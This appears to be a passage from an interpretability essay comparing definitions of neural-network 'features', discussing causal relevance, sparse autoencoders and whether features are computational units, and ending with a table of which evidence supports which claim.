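These definitions differ greatly from the 2019 one. Ilyas and colleagues need only an input distribution and a label to say that a feature is useful, whereas Barez and colleagues define features by reference to a network and a concept, without using a label. "Predictive" also means something different: it used to mean predicting the right answer, and now it means predicting whether the concept is present. A direction that tracks the background of a photograph and affects the output is a feature on the newer definition, even in a dataset where the background has zero usefulness, while a faint pattern that predicts "cat" but that no network has learned is a feature only on the older one.

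Joshi and colleagues, writing in 2026, do not require a feature to be causally relevant. They call any subspace of a layer's representation a feature, and treat its meaning and effects as questions that need further evidence. This separation helps describe the network that ignored the lower picture until Kirichenko and colleagues retrained its last layer. If a feature must affect the output, the network had no feature for the lower picture before the retraining and had one afterwards, although no activation had changed. It is clearer to say that the network represented the picture throughout and began to use it after the retraining.

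A test of causal relevance also doesn't show that a structure is the only one involved. Barez and colleagues caution that a direction that can steer a model towards or away from refusal may not be the only representation of refusal, or a complete one. The model may encode refusal across several layers and components, and researchers may have found just one convenient place to influence it.

A more basic objection is that features may not be the units in which a network computes. Suppose a layer records whether an animal is a cat or a dog and whether it is indoors or outdoors. Two directions, one for each property, can reconstruct the layer's activations exactly, and so can four, one for each combination. The second description is sparser because only one of its directions is active at a time, so a sparse autoencoder may well learn that one. Joshi and colleagues therefore hold that a sparse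 autoencoder gives a sparse description of the activations but does not establish that it is the only one.

Lampinen and colleagues (2025) give the extreme example of homomorphic encryption, which allows a computer to calculate with encrypted numbers without decrypting them. An observer without the key would find nothing meaningful in the intermediate values, yet the decrypted result is correct. The example proves that a system can reliably compute a function without intermediate states that resemble any feature an observer would think to look for, though ordinary training is unlikely to produce anything so well hidden.

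The objection is serious for anyone who wants a complete account of a network's computation, but it has less force against the narrower claim that the network uses a feature. Suppose we claim that making the animal furrier, with its outline unchanged, makes this network more likely to answer "cat". This can be true whether or not furriness is one of the network's basic units, because the claim is about how the output responds to a specified change, and many different internal descriptions are compatible with that response.

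The evidence required therefore depends on how much one wants to claim:

| Claim | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| The feature predicts the label. | A correlation or sign accuracy on examples that played no part in choosing the feature |
| The feature adds to what other features predict. | A lower loss for the best model with the feature than for the best model without it, within a stated class of models |
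| The network represents the feature. | Decoding from the activations on new inputs, clearly better than from an untrained network of the same design |
| The network's output depends on the feature. | A change in the output when the feature changes by a realistic amount and the plausible alternatives stay fixed |
| The network relies on one feature more than on another. | Comparable changes to both features on the same inputs, since variance in the activations is not enough |
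| A behaviour requires the feature. | Loss of the behaviour when the feature is removed, on every kind of input that the claim covers |
| The feature is enough to produce a behaviour. | The behaviour appears when the feature is added at a strength that occurs naturally, in each context that the claim covers |
| The network ignores the feature. | No change in the output when the feature changes, alone or together with features that could compensate for it |
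| The feature is a unit of the network's computation. | Interventions whose results rule out the other descriptions that fit the same activations and outputs |
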